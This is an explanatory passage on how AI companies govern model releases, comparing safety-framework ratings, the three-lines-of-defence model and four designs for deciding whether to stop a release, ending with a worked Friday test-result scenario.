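Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may exceed or fall short of what its framework promises. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests and abilities. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* also cautions that the institute's grades do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

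Scores are particularly unreliable as evidence about refusals. Raters can give 90% to a framework that establishes a committee with the power to reverse the chief executive, even if the committee never uses that power. The public learned from court testimony, rather than from any framework, that OpenAI's committee had twice requested a delay. Raters also cannot see whether a researcher who called for a pause still had a job a year later.

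The raters also judged whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could score well for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything, or for hiring outside auditors even if they knew little about AI.

Ratings may also change what companies publish. Stelling and colleagues give more credit for "will" than for "may", but California's fines for breaking a published framework give companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A company that changes "will" to "may" will probably lower its rating and reduce its legal risk, without changing anything it does.

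### Three lines of defence

Several of these criteria are based on a model that banks and other large companies use to divide up work on risk. Schuett applied it to AI in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). In this model, managers whose work creates a risk are responsible for controlling it. Risk specialists advise and challenge those managers. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board.

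At an AI developer, the head of research would be responsible for the risks of a training run, and an internal safety group would challenge the plan. An auditor might later find that the group had received the test results only a day before its recommendation was due. The auditor, who works for neither the head of research nor the safety group, would report this to the directors.

Auditors should not approve releases, because they would then have to audit their own decisions. The scope of their audits also matters. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy provided for outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. Reviewers limited to that question would find no violation if the chief executive read the safety group's advice, as the procedure required, and then ignored it.

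Internal audit is still rare in the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. Seven got 0% for it, and Microsoft's got the highest score, 50%. These companies may have internal auditors who check their accounts but not their models.

The three lines help organise advice and checking, but they do not specify who makes the final decision on a release. Proposals for assigning that decision fall into four broad designs.

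### Executives decide and the board may reverse

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the clearest example. This design is attractive because the people who know the most about the model and the business decide quickly, and everyone knows who is responsible.

The main objection is that the chief executive can capture the advisers by choosing them. OpenAI's leadership appoints members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms, so a chief executive who wanted agreeable advice could decline to reappoint the most stubborn members instead of overruling them.

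Defenders of the design could reply that technical advisers will nearly always be employees, because few outsiders know the models well enough, and that independence matters more on the board. This is a fair reply if the directors see all the advice, rather than only the cases the chief executive thinks worth mentioning. The company could send every recommendation to the board committee automatically and require the committee's consent before anyone removes the group's chair. Neither change would slow an ordinary release.

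The directors can be captured in the same way if the chief executive picks them. Under any design, someone outside management has to appoint the people at the top of the chain.

### An independent committee approves each release

The South Korean internet company Naver comes close to this design. Its board, or the board's risk management committee, makes the final decision about risks, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% for board oversight. Its governance score was only 18%, because Naver's framework contains little about audit, escalation or protection for staff who speak up.

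When Schuett and colleagues asked experts in 2023 what was missing from the survey's list, two proposed an internal review board, and another proposed independent boards to advise on safety and ethics. The influence of such a board depends largely on whether the company needs its approval. Hospitals' ethics committees influence medical research because a study of patients generally cannot begin without their approval. An ethics board that can only advise would add another adviser to the previous design but change nothing else.

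Critics object that committee members know too little, since they are part-time, did not build the model, and may depend on its builders for every fact. The usual reply is to put the burden of proof on the builders, who must submit a written safety case. The committee then has to judge whether the argument holds, which is easier than investigating the model from scratch. It also needs its own technical staff, because the builders choose the evidence in the safety case. Without a safety case or its own staff, the committee will probably either trust management or refuse whatever it does not understand.

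Requiring approval could also delay the response to an emergency. When the emergency calls for a restraint, the company can avoid this by requiring approval only for loosening restrictions and letting executives tighten them at any time. Delay is harder to avoid when the release is itself a safety measure, such as an update that closes a loophole criminals are already using. The committee could let its chair alone approve that kind of update for three days, with a full review afterwards.

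Someone also has to decide what counts as a release. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that developers alter their models almost weekly. A committee that had to approve every alteration would meet about 50 times a year and soon stop reading the documents. If it approved only models with a new name, the company could add a dangerous ability through an update without the committee's approval. In the 2023 survey, 80.4% of respondents agreed that developers should treat significant updates much like new models, but 13.7% disagreed, among the highest levels of disagreement for any statement.

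### Many people may stop the work and only a higher body may restart it

The 2025 proposal for a centralised AI project would give any worried member of staff a power modelled on stop-work authority on oil rigs. The person who first sees a danger could then act on it without persuading a chain of managers. Among AI developers, NVIDIA has a narrower version in its framework, which gives risk management teams "the authority and expertise to intervene". Staff also practise for emergencies in regular drills.

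When everyone holds a power, each person may leave it to someone else to use. Suppose ten people see an alarm, and each has an independent 30% chance of acting on it. At least one of them acts 97% of the time. If each person's chance falls to 3% because they assume a colleague is already dealing with it, nobody acts about 74% of the time. One duty officer who acts 80% of the time would then be far safer than the group.

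Everyone should keep the power to stop work, and the company should also name one person on each shift who, when an alarm is raised, must either stop work or write down why not. The written reason protects a careful officer if the alarm turns out to be real, and the duty to write one makes it harder to excuse an officer who does nothing. Drills also help, because people who have stopped a practice run know which button to press and whom to call.

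The rule for restarting work deserves at least as much care as the rule for halting it. If the head of research can lift a halt ten minutes after an engineer imposes it, the halt achieves very little and puts the engineer at odds with a powerful colleague. The higher body should therefore include people who are not responsible for the project's schedule. It also needs a deadline for its first review, or staff will hesitate to impose a halt that might last for weeks.

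### A threshold decides

The final design is meant to take the decision away from people inside the company by fixing it in advance. In the most prominent version, Altman and Brockman propose that all developers show adequate safeguards before passing an agreed capability limit.

The main appeal of a threshold that applies to every developer is that it addresses the fear of losing ground to rivals. Many existing frameworks address that fear by letting a company relax its restraints when competitors relax theirs. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model could release Meta from it. Stelling and colleagues warn that when one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has defended some flexibility because a fixed threshold puts a careful company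 at a disadvantage if careless ones carry on. A shared threshold would meet both concerns.

But a company that refuses to join can use the pause to catch up. Supporters might reply that a limit at the frontier would do little harm to the signatories while the outsiders are far behind, and that governments could make it compulsory later. This reply becomes less convincing as the outsiders get closer. The signatories could agree that the limit lapses once an outsider passes it, but then they would again depend on the least careful company, which they had set out to avoid.

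Ball proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers would join voluntarily and in return gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. Because several certifiers would compete, developers might be tempted to choose the most lenient, so Ball wants the government to oversee the certifiers and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. The protection could also make it harder for people injured by a certified company's model to win compensation.

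Thresholds also go out of date. Ball notes that many failed to capture reasoning models, which get much of their ability from training after the main run. He would therefore regulate the company and all its practices instead of setting a limit for each model. OpenAI's chief scientist has conceded that perplexity, the measure the company proposed, has a similar weakness.

A capability threshold still needs a ratifier, because someone has to choose the number, run the test and decide whether an ambiguous result counts. A company that does all three can also withdraw the threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

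### One Friday test result under each design

Suppose a company plans to release a model at 9 a.m. on Monday. At 4 p.m. on Friday, its testers report that they cannot rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. A proper test will take ten days. A rival is expected to release a similar model on Wednesday.

| Design | Who can stop the release | If nobody acts before Monday | Who can later let it go ahead |
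|---|---|---|---|
| Executives decide | Chief executive, or the board by reversing the decision | Model goes out | Chief executive |
| Committee approves | Committee or any executive | Model stays in, unless the committee has already approved it | Committee |
| Many may stop | Any tester | Model goes out | Higher body |
| Threshold decides | Whoever applies the threshold | Depends on how the threshold treats doubt | Whoever confirms that the safeguards are adequate |

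If executives decide, the safety group might meet on Saturday and recommend a ten-day delay. The chief executive could accept or release the model on Monday with its answers about biology blocked, which may be a sensible compromise if the block works. If the chief executive rejects the advice on Sunday evening, directors who object have one night to find out, meet and vote. A rule that a release against the group's advice must wait three working days would give them until the end of Wednesday. If the chief executive was right, the company would lose very little by waiting.

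If a committee must approve the release and has not yet done so, the model stays unreleased over the weekend without anyone having to take a stand. But the committee may well have approved it on Thursday, before the new result. Unless that approval lapses when important new evidence arrives, the model can still be released on Monday, even under the design that looks strictest. The testers also need a way to reach the committee directly, because the product team has little incentive to tell it that Thursday's papers are out of date.

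If any tester can stop the release, the one who found the problem can do so by 4.05 p.m. But if halts expire after 48 hours unless a senior person renews them, this one ends on Sunday afternoon, when the senior people may be at home, and the model goes out on schedule. A halt should last until the higher body has looked at it. That body could meet on Monday morning and would face the same choice as the chief executive or the committee, except that the model would already be on hold.

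Under a threshold, the result depends on how the rule is worded. If the rule applies only once tests show that a model can help a novice, the release goes ahead, because the testers have not shown this. If the company must first rule the ability out, the release stops. A limit based only on perplexity might not apply, because the model could be below it and still know too much about biology. A private certifier of the kind Ball proposes would probably not be working that weekend. It might review months later whether the company had met its standard of care, and expecting that review would give the company more reason to delay the release.

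The rival's release on Wednesday puts pressure on whoever decides whether to delay. If the company acts alone, a ten-day delay lets the rival reach customers first, perhaps with a less carefully tested model. If both companies have agreed to rule out the ability before release, and the rival's testers have the same doubt, both have to wait. Each company then has to trust the other's testers to report their doubts.
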